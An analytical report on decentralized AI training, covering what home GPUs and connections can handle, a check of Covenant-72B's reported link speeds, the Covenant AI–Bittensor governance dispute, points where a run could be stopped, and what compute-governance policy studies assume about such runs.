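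In the most ambitious projection of what could follow, Miahi estimates that Pluralis's systems could reach idle NVIDIA gaming cards with a combined power of about 3 gigawatts and idle Apple computers with another 5, which together would rival the largest data centres under construction. Contributors had at most 60 cards in Pluralis-8B at one time. At around 450 watts each, those cards draw about 27 kilowatts, or roughly one three-hundred-thousandth of that 8 gigawatts. Much of the idle hardware would fail the current requirements for memory and connection speed, and its owners would have to want to join.

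## Calculations and experiments on what home hardware can do

Memory was the main reason INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B needed servers with eight data-centre GPUs. Slow home connections were a second obstacle. Better compression has since removed much of that obstacle, but attempts to get around the memory limit have so far worked only on small models or, as in Pluralis-8B, with a lot of help from the organiser's own machines.

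### How much memory training takes

Training usually takes 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages of past gradients, which help set the size of the next change to the parameter. A 10-billion-parameter model such as INTELLECT-1 therefore needs 160 gigabytes, and Covenant-72B needs about 1,150.

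| Machine | GPU memory | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| One home card | 24 GB | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 40 billion parameters |
| Eight B200s | about 1,440 GB | 90 billion parameters |

Training INTELLECT-1 takes almost 7 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte card, and training Covenant-72B takes 48 times. The practical limits are lower than those in the table, because training also needs memory for intermediate results.

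Developers can reduce this memory by storing each running average in 1 byte instead of 4. That lowers the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 10, so INTELLECT-1 would need 100 gigabytes. But Covenant-72B's 72 billion parameters alone take up 144 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, so no saving on the rest would fit the model onto a home card.

Software can also move some of the numbers into a computer's ordinary memory. Jaghouar and colleagues did this with the values that INTELLECT-1's nodes needed only for the exchanges: a copy of the model, the pseudo-gradient, and a record of earlier updates. At 4 bytes per value, these take up 120 gigabytes. A server can easily hold that much, but it is several times the memory of most home computers.

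### Uploading from a home connection

Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. (A byte is 8 bits, so this is 7.5 megabytes per second.) It calculates that conventional training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years over such connections. Low-communication training changes this a great deal, but INTELLECT-1's version of it would still have been too slow for a server in somebody's home:

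1. The nodes rounded each value in the pseudo-gradient to 1 byte, so 10 billion values took up 10 gigabytes.
2. In a ring, the nodes pass pieces of the pseudo-gradient around once to add them up and again to distribute the totals. With 14 nodes, each one sends 2 × 13/14 × 10 = 18.6 gigabytes.
3. At 60 megabits per second, this takes about 41 minutes.

The nodes trained for 38 minutes between exchanges, so a server on a home connection would have spent over half its time waiting. The other nodes would have waited too, because an exchange around a ring runs at the speed of the slowest link. INTELLECT-1's actual links carried 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, 8 to 67 times as much as the home connection.

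This calculation is for a home with eight H100s. An ordinary gaming computer would train much more slowly, so its connection would matter less. An RTX 3090, at the 35.6 trillion operations per second given earlier, would take about 57 hours to do the same 100 steps, about 90 times as long as one of INTELLECT-1's servers. A 41-minute exchange would add only about 1% to that time. So if the card had enough memory, its connection would be fast enough, but the organiser would need about 90 such cards to replace each server.

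The result also depends on how many steps INTELLECT-1 trained between exchanges. Jaghouar and colleagues called their choice of 100 conservative. With 500 steps, even the eight-GPU server would have trained for 190 minutes between exchanges and spent 82% of its time training.

Compression helps even more. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduced SparseLoCo, the method that Covenant-72B used. In one experiment, eight nodes trained a 512-million-parameter model with SparseLoCo, sending 17 megabytes per exchange, compared with 512 megabytes for DiLoCo. The model's loss, or prediction error, was 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for conventional training. With Covenant-72B's 146-fold compression, an INTELLECT-1 node would have had to upload about 0.27 gigabytes, which would take 37 seconds on the home connection.

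Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth won't limit the size of decentralized runs soon. It estimates that if INTELLECT-1's nodes had halved the precision of their pseudo-gradients and sent only a quarter of the values, they could have trained a model eight times as large, with 80 billion parameters. But a model that size needs 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so scaling up this way requires bigger servers, which are even less like home computers.

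### Checking Covenant-72B's link speeds

Covenant-72B's "commodity internet" links had stated limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Sarfi and colleagues timed the exchange for a 70-billion-parameter model with 20 peers, using a test node that stayed within these limits. Each exchange took 70 seconds on average, and Covenant AI reports the same time per exchange for the full run.

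These figures don't seem to fit together:

1. A peer sends 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block. For 72 billion parameters, this comes to 1.97 gigabytes. (It is also 1/146 of the uncompressed size at 4 bytes per value, which matches the compression that Covenant AI reports.)
2. Uploading 1.97 gigabytes at 110 megabits per second takes 2.4 minutes, already twice the reported total.
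3. Each peer then downloads up to 20 such files. At 500 megabits per second, this takes 10.5 minutes.

An earlier test by Sarfi and colleagues has the same problem. They report an average of 12 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, but with 15 peers and the same compression, the downloads would take about 52 seconds at the stated speed, and the upload another 16.

There are several possible explanations:

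- **Megabytes instead of megabits.** At 500 megabytes per second, the 20 downloads would take 79 seconds and the upload 18. This is roughly the right total, and slightly smaller files would bring it down to 70 seconds. The test node's download speed would then have been 4 gigabits per second, as fast as INTELLECT-1's best links.
- **Speeds per GPU.** If each of a server's eight GPUs had its own download running at 500 megabits per second, the total would again be 4 gigabits per second. A server has eight GPUs and a byte has eight bits, so the timings cannot distinguish this explanation from the first.
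- **Overlapping transfers.** Peers could download files while their GPUs were still training, and the 70 seconds might include only the time they spent waiting. But Sarfi and colleagues call it the "total communication time", and peers can't send a pseudo-gradient before they have finished the round's training.
- **Smaller files.** Sarfi and colleagues developed a more compact way to record the positions, which would reduce each file to about 1.4 gigabytes. The downloads would still take more than seven minutes.
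- **Averaged measurements.** A monitoring tool that averages over several minutes would understate a short burst of traffic.

The July 2026 revision of the SparseLoCo paper repeats the speeds without explaining them, and Covenant AI does not seem to have published a correction. The first two explanations fit best, but neither is confirmed. Each upload had a timestamp, so Covenant AI could probably settle the question from its records.

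Because of this mismatch, the published figures are poor evidence that a connection of 500 megabits per second was enough to keep eight B200s busy. At the stated speeds and full file size, a peer would have spent about 13 minutes communicating for every 20 minutes of training, so its GPUs would have been working 61% of the time, not the reported 94.5%. Training would have been inefficient at that rate, but still possible. The mismatch does not cast doubt on the model or on the open admission of peers.

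Even over a typical home connection, uploading would have taken only 4.4 minutes per round. Downloading is harder because every peer fetches every selected file. With 1,000 peers instead of 20, each would have to download about 2 terabytes per round, which would take nearly nine hours at 500 megabits per second. A run with thousands of home computers would need another way to combine their updates.

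### Splitting one copy among weak machines

Several weak machines can share the memory burden if each holds only part of the model, as in Node0 and Pluralis-8B. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reviews tests of this idea that predate both. In one, developers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on T4s, small data-centre GPUs with about as much memory as a mid-range gaming card, and training was roughly 20% slower than in a conventional cluster. In another, volunteers using consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a run that would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100s, an older data-centre GPU. The review gives the T4s' link speed as 500 megabytes per second, far faster than a home connection, but this could be another mix-up of bits and bytes.

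Covenant AI has been trying to include weaker machines in its own runs. Templar Research said in its progress report on Covenant-72B that it was working to reduce the computing power each participant needed. Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested one approach in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, in which participants with a large server train a full copy of the model and weaker participants form groups that each share one copy.

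As in Node0, each member must pass on its results for every piece of text. Between two layers, a model represents each token as a list of d numbers. Obeidi and colleagues subtract a part that the receiver can compute itself, then multiply the rest by a fixed random matrix to get a shorter list of k numbers. The receiver uses the same matrix to approximately reconstruct the original list. If k = d/8, the group sends 87.5% less data.

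One experiment trained a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, using eight copies of the model, each split into four stages. Without compression between stages, the loss was 2.73.

| Reduction in data sent | Increase in loss, all copies compressed | Increase in loss, half of the copies compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 95.8% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 99.0% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| 99.9% | 12.4% | 9.8% |

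The mixed arrangement does better because compression biases the updates in a consistent direction. If this bias is B and a share α of the copies trains without compression, the bias in the average update falls to (1 − α)B. The weak participants therefore benefit from having well-connected servers in the same run.

Training on more text can make up for most of the drop in quality from compression. With half of the copies compressed and 20% more text, the loss was 2.75, almost the same as without compression.

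The effect on larger models is less clear. At 87.5% compression of all copies, the loss rose by about 2% for a model with 178 million parameters, 4% for 512 million and 6% for 1 billion. Obeidi and colleagues describe the 1-billion-parameter result as consistent with those for the smaller models, but the increase in loss grew with each model size. The 1-billion-parameter test also used fewer copies and shorter passages, so the three results may not form a real trend. Still, they give no reason to expect the increase to disappear at 70 billion parameters.

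Obeidi and colleagues calculated that GPUs sharing a 70-billion-parameter model could be busy more than 97% of the time with links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second, but they did not train a model of that size. In this calculation, only four participants share each copy of the model, so each would need about 280 gigabytes of GPU memory and would be "weak" only compared with a server with eight B200s.

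With 24-gigabyte cards, a copy would need about 47 participants, or 48 to leave a little room. A rough estimate shows how much harder this would be over home connections:

1. A model of this size typically represents each token with 8,192 numbers. At 2 bytes each, a passage of 2,048 tokens takes up 34 megabytes.
2. A card in the middle of the chain sends this much forward and the same amount backward. At 60 megabits per second, the two uploads take about 9 seconds.
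3. The card's own calculations for the passage take about half a second at the RTX 3090's speed.
4. Compression of 87.5% cuts the uploads to 1.1 seconds, which is still twice as long as the calculations. At 95.8%, they take 0.4 seconds, and the card could stay busy if it sent one passage while working on the next.

So home connections might just be fast enough, but the loss would be 5% to 6% higher if the results for the small model carried over. The estimate leaves out delays between cards, and one missing or slow card could hold up the other 47. Pluralis dealt with this problem by having several machines for every stage, including machines of its own.

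### Training the parts separately

BlockTrain, a method from the company Spheroid Labs, avoids most of this traffic. In ordinary training, the first layers of a model can't improve until an error signal travels back from the last. BlockTrain gives each group of layers, or block, its own task. A worker adds random noise to the correct answer and trains its block to recover the original from the noisy version and the preceding text. Different blocks learn to handle different amounts of noise, and the finished model applies them in order, starting from pure noise. Workers exchange updates only with others that have the same block.

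*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* reports a loss of 1.359 for a model with three blocks, against about 1.32 for the same kind of model trained in the usual way. The difference is small, but the model had only about 40 million parameters and learned to predict single bytes of text. At 16 bytes per parameter, it would take up about 0.6 gigabytes, so any gaming card could have trained it without BlockTrain. The company says each worker needed roughly 500 times less memory than the "accounted full stack", but splitting a model into three equal blocks can only reduce memory about threefold. The larger figure presumably refers to a much bigger model that the company did not train.

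None of the reported tests used home computers. In one, six workers ran on a single server with eight A100s and reached a loss of 1.385. In another, two A100s and a GH200, also a data-centre chip, exchanged 15 gigabytes over the public internet. The loss fell to 1.811 in a short run, which shows that the communication worked but gives little evidence of final quality.

Spheroid Labs also simulated unreliable participants on one GPU. The loss was 1.913 when 86% of the updates arrived in time, practically the same as the 1.910 with all of them, but it rose to 2.290 when only 22% arrived. BlockTrain could therefore work with some home computers going offline, but an organiser would have to wait for most of the slow ones.

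The paper's largest model has 75.8 billion parameters. The company filled it with random values, rather than training it, to measure how quickly three machines could run it together.

### Slow links and lighter jobs

Other recent experiments focus on the internet connection. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes training an 800-million-parameter model on passages of 132,000 tokens, each split across eight A100s. Over links of 300 megabits per second, ordinary training was more than 20 times slower than in a data centre. Compression removed nearly all of this slowdown, and the resulting model was slightly better than the conventional one. This is good evidence about internet links but weaker evidence about home hardware, because an A100 has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory and costs far more than a gaming card.

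To handle many participants, *SPICE* (2026) has each node exchange a small part of its model with several neighbours instead of a larger part with a few. This limited the loss in quality as the number of model copies grew. The smaller exchanges also made training faster when bandwidth was limited, and training kept much of that speed when links temporarily slowed down. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) lets a participant with a slow connection do fewer training steps so that the others don't have to wait. Its figures for a 70-billion-parameter model are calculated, assuming that one participant has a fifth of the others' bandwidth.

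Home machines may be better suited to adapting existing models than to training new ones. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) proposes a method for adapting models on consumer-grade GPUs connected at hundreds of megabits per second. It reports training more than 40 times as fast as without compression, with results at least as good. Adapting a model usually takes much less computing than training it from scratch, so fewer volunteers could finish the job, but they would depend on whoever trained the original.

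Reinforcement learning is easy to distribute when contributors only generate answers, but much harder when they also update the model. According to Templar Research's *Introducing PULSELoCo*, a new method lets nodes training a 7-billion-parameter model keep their GPUs busy 90% of the time with a link speed of 2.6 gigabits per second instead of 44. That is still more than 40 times a typical home upload speed.

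### How large such networks could grow

Even if home computers can do the work, an organiser would have to find enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in decentralized runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and December 2025, or about 20-fold per year. The largest conventional runs grew about fivefold per year but used around 1,000 times as much computing. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI considers this technically feasible but unlikely this decade, because the developers would struggle to gather enough computing power.

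It uses two earlier networks to estimate how far they could get:

| Network | Size | Possible training run |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, at its peak | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second | 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days |
| Bitcoin | Equipment worth about $30 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ operations, if the same money bought AI chips |

A training run on the scale of Folding@home would be similar in size to the one that produced GPT-4. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute.

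Epoch AI adds that the current growth could therefore last three to six years, which looks too long. At 20-fold growth per year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8 years. Three to six years would be about right for fourfold annual growth, the rate at which decentralized training has been gaining on conventional training. If the size estimates are correct, growth would have to slow sooner than Epoch AI suggests.

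The Folding@home figure also overstates what similar hardware could do in training, because the project's computers ran separate simulations and did not have to keep a shared model synchronized. Matching Folding@home's peak would take about 68,000 RTX 3090s running at full speed. In groups of 48, those GPUs could hold around 1,400 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, but the quality of the trained model falls as the number of copies rises.

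Epoch AI assumes that every eightfold increase in the number of copies divides the useful computing by 1.5. Using 1,400 copies would therefore divide it by about 4, leaving 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about ten times as much as was used to train Covenant-72B.

That is a long extrapolation from tests with eight copies, and newer methods may do better. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests with 50 steps between exchanges, going from 8 copies to 32 raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.81 to 2.93. SparseLoCo's best losses were lower but rose almost as much, from 2.78 to 2.88.

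### Were Folding@home and Bitcoin made up of home machines?

Folding@home relied on volunteers, many of whom surely used their home computers. Epoch AI does not say how many, so the peak may also include servers that companies and universities lent to the project. Folding@home is still the better precedent for a network of homes, and it gives the lower of the two estimates.

Bitcoin is a much weaker precedent. Its network started with a few personal computers, as Jaghouar and colleagues point out, but people now mine with machines that do nothing else. Epoch AI's $30 billion figure is based on the costs of IREN, an industrial miner. IREN put the cost of one exahash per second, a measure of mining speed, at $30 million, including $18.9 million for machines and about $11 million for a site with 15 megawatts of power. Multiplying by Bitcoin's 943 exahashes per second gives $28 billion and 14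 gigawatts. This calculation applies the costs of large industrial sites to the whole network and doesn't show who owned the machines.

Epoch AI also mentions idle AI chips as a possible source of computing power. It counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, while the largest data centres have about 300,000 each. The worldwide total covers NVIDIA's AI chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so most of it is in data centres too. Using these chips when they are idle could spread training across more owners and locations without using home computers.

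Jaghouar and colleagues expect payment to help decentralized training grow, as it helped Bitcoin, but payment also attracts professionals. A company with cheap electricity and a building full of GPUs can usually earn more per dollar than someone with one gaming card, so a training network that grew as large as Bitcoin might well end up in buildings like that.

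## Disputes and interruptions: who could stop or change a run

A training run can lose its participants, its organisers can turn against it, or a government can order the companies behind it to stop. Participants have left many times, and the runs usually carried on. Organisers fell out publicly on Bittensor in April 2026, but Covenant-72B was already finished. No government is known to have ordered anyone to stop a decentralized run.

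### Losing participants

INTELLECT-1's nodes passed their pseudo-gradients around a ring, so a node that vanished during an exchange interrupted all the others. The software then dropped the missing node and retried the exchange with the rest. A node that left on purpose sent a final signal, so the others did not have to wait for it to time out. Jaghouar and colleagues found that training coped well with gradual changes in the number of nodes.

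The run coped less well when 4 of 12 nodes dropped out together. Losing so many nodes at once can make training unstable, and the team went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Jaghouar and colleagues do not give the cause of the dropout or the amount of work lost. The run continued only because someone could choose a checkpoint and restart the remaining nodes from it.

Covenant-72B was better prepared for peers leaving. Each peer uploaded its own file, so when one disappeared, the others had one fewer file to download. Spare peers were usually available to replace it. When participation stayed low, the team extended the training schedule. Pluralis-8B also recovered after a large group of nodes left at once.

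Runs can therefore tolerate ordinary departures, but they are at risk if many nodes leave together because they share an owner or a cloud provider. Nobody has published how many operators controlled the 70 or more UIDs in Covenant-72B, so it is unclear how few operators could have stalled the run by leaving.

### Control points in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

Each run also depended on a few services and decisions that the participants did not control:

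| Function | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whose work counts | Master store that tracked live nodes | Validator that scored the peers |
| Carrying the updates | Private network through Tailscale | Storage at Cloudflare |
| Setting code, data and learning rate | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI |
| Paying for the machines | Sponsors, mostly through Prime Intellect's platform | Peers, who earned Bittensor tokens |
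| Hosting the published model | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |

Besides INTELLECT-1's master store, Jaghouar and colleagues ran several parallel stores to manage communication. Each served only the GPUs that held one slice of the model, so these stores were not backups. After a failure, they could have conflicting records of which nodes were present.

The run used a private network because the program that exchanged the pseudo-gradients required every machine to have an address on one. Tailscale provided the network and encrypted its traffic. The team found that Tailscale slowed traffic between continents and wanted to replace it with software that works over ordinary internet addresses. That would have removed one company from the run, but whoever kept the list of nodes could still have excluded a participant.

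Prime Intellect also chose the training data. About 80% of the way through the run, the team raised the share of educational web pages from 55% to 80%, cut computer code from 20% to 10%, and dropped a mathematics collection. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no vote among the contributors. A sponsor who disliked the change could stop paying for a server but had no other obvious way to object.

The peers in Covenant-72B exchanged their pseudo-gradients through storage they rented from Cloudflare, a large American internet company. Lidin and colleagues chose this partly so that peers would not need direct connections to each other. Each peer had its own storage, so losing one account would have removed only that peer. But Cloudflare could have closed every account, and could have found them easily because the peers published their storage locations on the blockchain. Other companies sell similar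 storage, so the team could probably have changed the software and moved the exchange elsewhere.

Covenant AI prepared the training text in advance and hosted it for the peers to download. It also chose a different mixture for the last 14.2 billion tokens, with more instructions, code and mathematics. The peers ran their own machines and could have refused such changes, but a peer that refused would have scored badly with the validator and risked losing its place and its income. This let the organisers steer the run without controlling the peers' machines.

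Hugging Face hosts the published versions of INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B, and could remove all three from its site. This would make them harder to find but would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

### The break between Covenant AI and Bittensor

Covenant-72B also depended on Bittensor, which supplied the participants' slots and their pay. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced on 9 April 2026, US time, that the company was leaving the network. Covenant AI ran three subnets there: Templar, which had trained Covenant-72B; Basilica, the marketplace for computing power; and Grail, for reinforcement learning. The Block reported that Dare called Bittensor's distributed governance "decentralization theatre" and wrote that its co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the network.

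Steeves replied the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) gives his answers to the specific allegations:

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended the subnets' token rewards | He had no power to do so and only sold tokens, as any holder can | Sales can lower a subnet's rewards |
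| He removed the team's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting "genuine, honest criticism" | Steeves admits a temporary restriction |
| He "deprecated" the subnets' infrastructure | He was not sure what this meant | Very little |
| He used large token sales to apply pressure | The sales were under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Steeves admits the sales but disputes their size and purpose |
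| He controlled the group that approves upgrades | He did not address this | Three people held the power, but it is unclear who directed them |

Dare and Steeves could both be partly right about the rewards. Since late 2025, a subnet's share of new TAO has depended on how much TAO investors put into the subnet's own token, minus how much they take out. A large holder can therefore reduce a subnet's rewards by selling, without any special privileges. But the network uses a moving average of this net flow over about 87 days, according to *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026), so one day's sales count for only around 1% or 2% of the average. Steeves's sales would have had to be very large compared with normal trading to cut the rewards off quickly. The size of those sales should be recorded on the blockchain, but press accounts of the dispute don't give it.

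Steeves said he sold because the three subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' tokens. This roughly fits what is known about Templar after Covenant-72B. But destroying that large a share was not unusual on Bittensor. Gaspar reports that, a week after the dispute, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of their miners' tokens.

### Who held the upgrade keys

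Dare's broader complaint about governance has better support, some of it from Bittensor itself. In a roadmap written before the dispute, Bittensor said that the Opentensor Foundation, the small team that created the network, had kept "careful operational control since its inception". The Foundation appointed three developers, known as the Triumvirate, who held the keys for changing the network's software, and any two of them could approve a change. The Foundation also controlled the production of new blocks, the batches of transactions that make up the blockchain.

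Two people could therefore replace the program that distributes rewards and registers participants. In principle, they could have used this power to cut off a subnet, even if Steeves had no dedicated control for doing so. The Foundation could also have kept particular transactions, such as a miner's registration, out of new blocks. There is no sign that it used either power against Covenant AI.

None of this confirms that Steeves gave the orders, and Dare's claim that he deployed changes unilaterally remains an allegation. To do that, he would have needed two of the keys or another keyholder who followed his instructions, and Bittensor doesn't name the keyholders in its descriptions of the arrangement.

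TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*, published about two months before the break, had already noted that the arrangement "centralizes authority". Bittensor had been planning a replacement, in which two of the Triumvirate's three members would first approve a proposal. The change would then take effect after a delay of one to two days, unless a group of up to 32 large validators and subnet owners cancelled it by a 51% vote.

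According to Bittensor's *Governance* (2026), this system had been designed but was not yet in use in mid-2026, and there was no on-chain voting because developers had removed the old voting system. The system was still not in use in August, according to Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), which also notes that the second stage will add no check on the Triumvirate until its seats are filled. Gaspar gives the end of 2026 as the target for fully decentralized governance.

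### The case against Covenant AI

Many people on Bittensor were angrier with Dare than with Steeves. Dare had just accused Steeves of using token sales as a weapon, but within hours of the announcement exchanged Covenant AI's subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) cites two transfers on the blockchain, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO. The prices of the three subnets' tokens fell by as much as 40% almost at once, and TAO dropped from $338 to $285 in two hours. Critics called the sale a "rug pull", a term for when founders sell their tokens and abandon the other investors.

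The owner of another subnet, known as Fish, also accused Dare of ingratitude. According to Fish, Steeves built the first versions of Templar and Grail, gave them to Dare for free, found developers and donated startup funds. Steeves and Dare had worked closely together, since both are co-authors of the Gauntlet paper by Lidin and colleagues. Fish meant the account as a defence of Steeves, but it also suggests that one person had a great deal of influence over who ran the network's best-known subnet.

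Dare's sale is good evidence that Covenant AI put its own money ahead of its investors' interests, but it doesn't show that the complaint about governance was false. Gaspar writes that Steeves "dispelled" many of the allegations. That seems too generous, because Steeves had not answered the allegation about the upgrade keys. Gaspar also declares a financial interest in attention to Bittensor.

### Subnet 3 under new operators

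Bittensor's supporters saw the aftermath as proof of its resilience. The morning after the announcement, macrozack wrote in a Bittensor newsletter, in *Breaking of the Covenant*, that "the ecosystem has held". BlockEden.xyz wrote that community miners had restarted all three subnets from public code "without a central operator", and took this as an argument for decentralization.

That doesn't match other accounts of subnet 3. On 11 April, TAO Daily's *Is Subnet 3 a Buy Right Now?* reported that no new team had been confirmed. Two days later, the subnet was training again because Steeves, the network's co-founder, had rebuilt it as Teutonic. He wrote the rules under which miners did the training.

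The episode shows that a subnet can outlast the company that runs it. The slots and reward system remained, and miners came back within days. It is much weaker evidence that a training run can outlast its organiser, because Covenant-72B was already complete and Teutonic started again with a far smaller model. It is also weak evidence of censorship resistance. Steeves, whom Dare had accused of having too much power, rescued the subnet himself, so the case does not show what would have happened if he had wanted to keep it closed.

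Days after the break, Dare still held the subnet's owner key, and TAO Daily quotes Steeves asking people not to buy the subnet's token until this was resolved. This is evidence in Steeves's favour, because if he controlled everything on Bittensor, he could have had the key reassigned, though he may have had that power and chosen not to use it.

Bittensor's main response was a scheme called Conviction, which lets people lock up a subnet's tokens as a sign of commitment and is eventually meant to let them replace its owner. According to TAO Daily's *Conviction is live. Here's how to track which subnets are locking up*, the scheme was voluntary when it went live in late May, and the takeover mechanism was still switched off. Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet* explains that a challenger would have to acquire 10% of the stake and lock it publicly for two months, while the owner could match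 the amount at any time and receive full credit immediately. This could help investors replace an owner who has sold their tokens and left, but it would do little against a hostile owner who still has plenty of them.

The team behind Chutes, the largest subnet, suggests a more direct safeguard, smart contracts that prevent a founder from acting alone. In TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, it offers to help other teams set them up.

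### If a government ordered companies to stop

Governments have had little reason to interfere with these runs, because the models were far behind the leading ones. The lack of shutdowns is therefore not evidence that the runs would have survived an attempt to stop them.

An order to Prime Intellect would probably have been enough to stop INTELLECT-1, because the company managed the training and resold most of the servers. The 30 contributors could have rented new servers elsewhere, but they would have needed a new private network, a new master store and someone to run them. Consilience and Pluralis-8B were similarly vulnerable because each relied on a single company to admit participants.

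Covenant-72B would have been harder to stop because peers could join without approval and many were anonymous. But a government could have acted without finding them, by ordering Covenant AI to stop maintaining the run, Cloudflare to close the storage accounts, or the Opentensor Foundation to block the subnet. It could also have told cloud companies to look for customers running the training software on servers with eight B200s.

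An order binds only those within a government's reach, so peers and companies in other countries might have continued the run. They would have needed different storage and a validator whose scores the network accepted. If the Foundation had obeyed the order too, they would also have needed another way to register and pay participants. This is possible, but nobody has tried it.

### Resuming from public checkpoints

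Supporters' best reply is that a run doesn't have to survive an attack if someone else can continue it afterwards. Gaspar argues that others could continue Covenant AI's work because it was open source. Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1's training software, data and intermediate checkpoints. Covenant AI released checkpoints from during and after training, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Even if a government closed a company, it couldn't easily recall files that people around the world had already copied.

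To resume a run like Covenant-72B halfway through, a new group would need several things:

1. **A recent checkpoint.** Somebody outside the organisation must have copied it before the interruption. Covenant-72B's 144 gigabytes fit on an ordinary hard drive.
2. **The training state.** The other values that the software tracks during training take up about 860 gigabytes more, and published models usually leave them out. A new group could rebuild them by restarting gently. Covenant-72B's original warm-up took 1,500 steps, or about 18 hours, so this would be a nuisance rather than a serious obstacle.
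3. **The data and settings.** The group would have to know which text the model had already seen and how the learning rate was supposed to change. Most of Covenant-72B's text came from a public collection, which makes this easier.
4. **Enough machines.** Seventeen servers with eight B200s each, for the remaining 45 days, would have cost about $340,000 at the rental prices of early March 2026 and $730,000 at those of mid-April.
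5. **An accepted coordinator.** Without one, two groups might resume separately, produce two different models and split the available machines.
6. **Money for the participants.** Covenant-72B's peers earned tokens. Gaspar notes that a team leaving Bittensor might not be able to bring its anonymous miners along, and a run forced off the network would have the same problem.

INTELLECT-1's restart after losing four nodes shows that resuming an interrupted run is technically possible, at least for the original team with its servers still running. No outsiders are known to have finished an interrupted run. They could have tried with Consilience, since Nous ended it far short of its planned length and the model and software were public. Perhaps nobody wanted to, because the model was not very good. Lidin and colleagues measured its score on the MMLU knowledge test at 24.2%, about the same as random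 guessing.

Public checkpoints make it harder to destroy the results of a run. They help less with continuing the training, which still takes expensive servers and an organiser. After a government order, that organiser would also have to avoid being found while recruiting in public. This would be difficult in a permissionless run, because the instructions for connecting have to be open to strangers, and the authorities can read them too.

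## Laws and policy studies: what they assume about such runs

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on compute governance, which means controlling the chips, data centres and cloud services that training needs. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, quotes the standard case for it from a paper by Sastry and colleagues, who describe compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable, and produced via an extremely concentrated supply chain". Each property gives a government something to work with:

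- A large training run takes big buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it.
- A government can stop a company from buying chips, but it can't easily stop anyone from reading a published algorithm.
- Officials can count chips and operations, which gives them a rough idea of how capable a model will be before anyone has trained it.
- Only a few companies make advanced chips, so a rule that binds those companies affects nearly everyone who trains large models.

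A run spread over thousands of private computers would be much harder to detect, and governments would struggle to keep people out of it. But it would still need chips from the same makers. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B ran on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, and Node0 accepted only NVIDIA cards. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful even if decentralized training grows.

### Policy studies and the runs they cite

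In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues were among the first to warn policymakers about these runs. They argue that governments should be able to shut down a dangerous model, and that today governments usually could, even if anyone can download the model. Running a model for many users takes specialised chips, mostly in large clusters that a government can find. But a true peer-to-peer network might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

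Kryś and colleagues base their prediction that decentralised training networks are coming mainly on INTELLECT-1 and the Nous 15B run. They describe such training as community-driven but do not ask who supplied the machines, most of which came from commercial data centres. They also write that decentralised runs "do not rely on a single point of control", although a single company managed INTELLECT-1, their main example. They do call for an estimate of how much computing power consumer GPUs and smaller clusters could provide.

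*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the 2026 review of ways to monitor and restrict AI chips, relies largely on Kryś and colleagues for its discussion of decentralized training and again uses INTELLECT-1 as the example. It warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also cites Mueller, who is more sceptical. He calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The review rates cloud companies' billing records as a monitoring tool that regulators could use today, but does not discuss whether INTELLECT-1's nodes had left such records.

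Epoch AI looked at more runs, including Consilience, Templar's network and an earlier Pluralis model. It notes that many proposals for regulating AI depend on decentralized training staying far behind the leading models. In its view, decentralized projects limit which models regulation can affect, at least where enforcement relies on training happening in large data centres.

That conclusion depends on where the nodes are. A run can avoid one large cluster and still take place entirely inside large data centres, with a few servers in each. INTELLECT-1 probably came close to this, since it ran in up to eight data centres. Epoch AI doesn't report who owned the nodes in the runs it lists.

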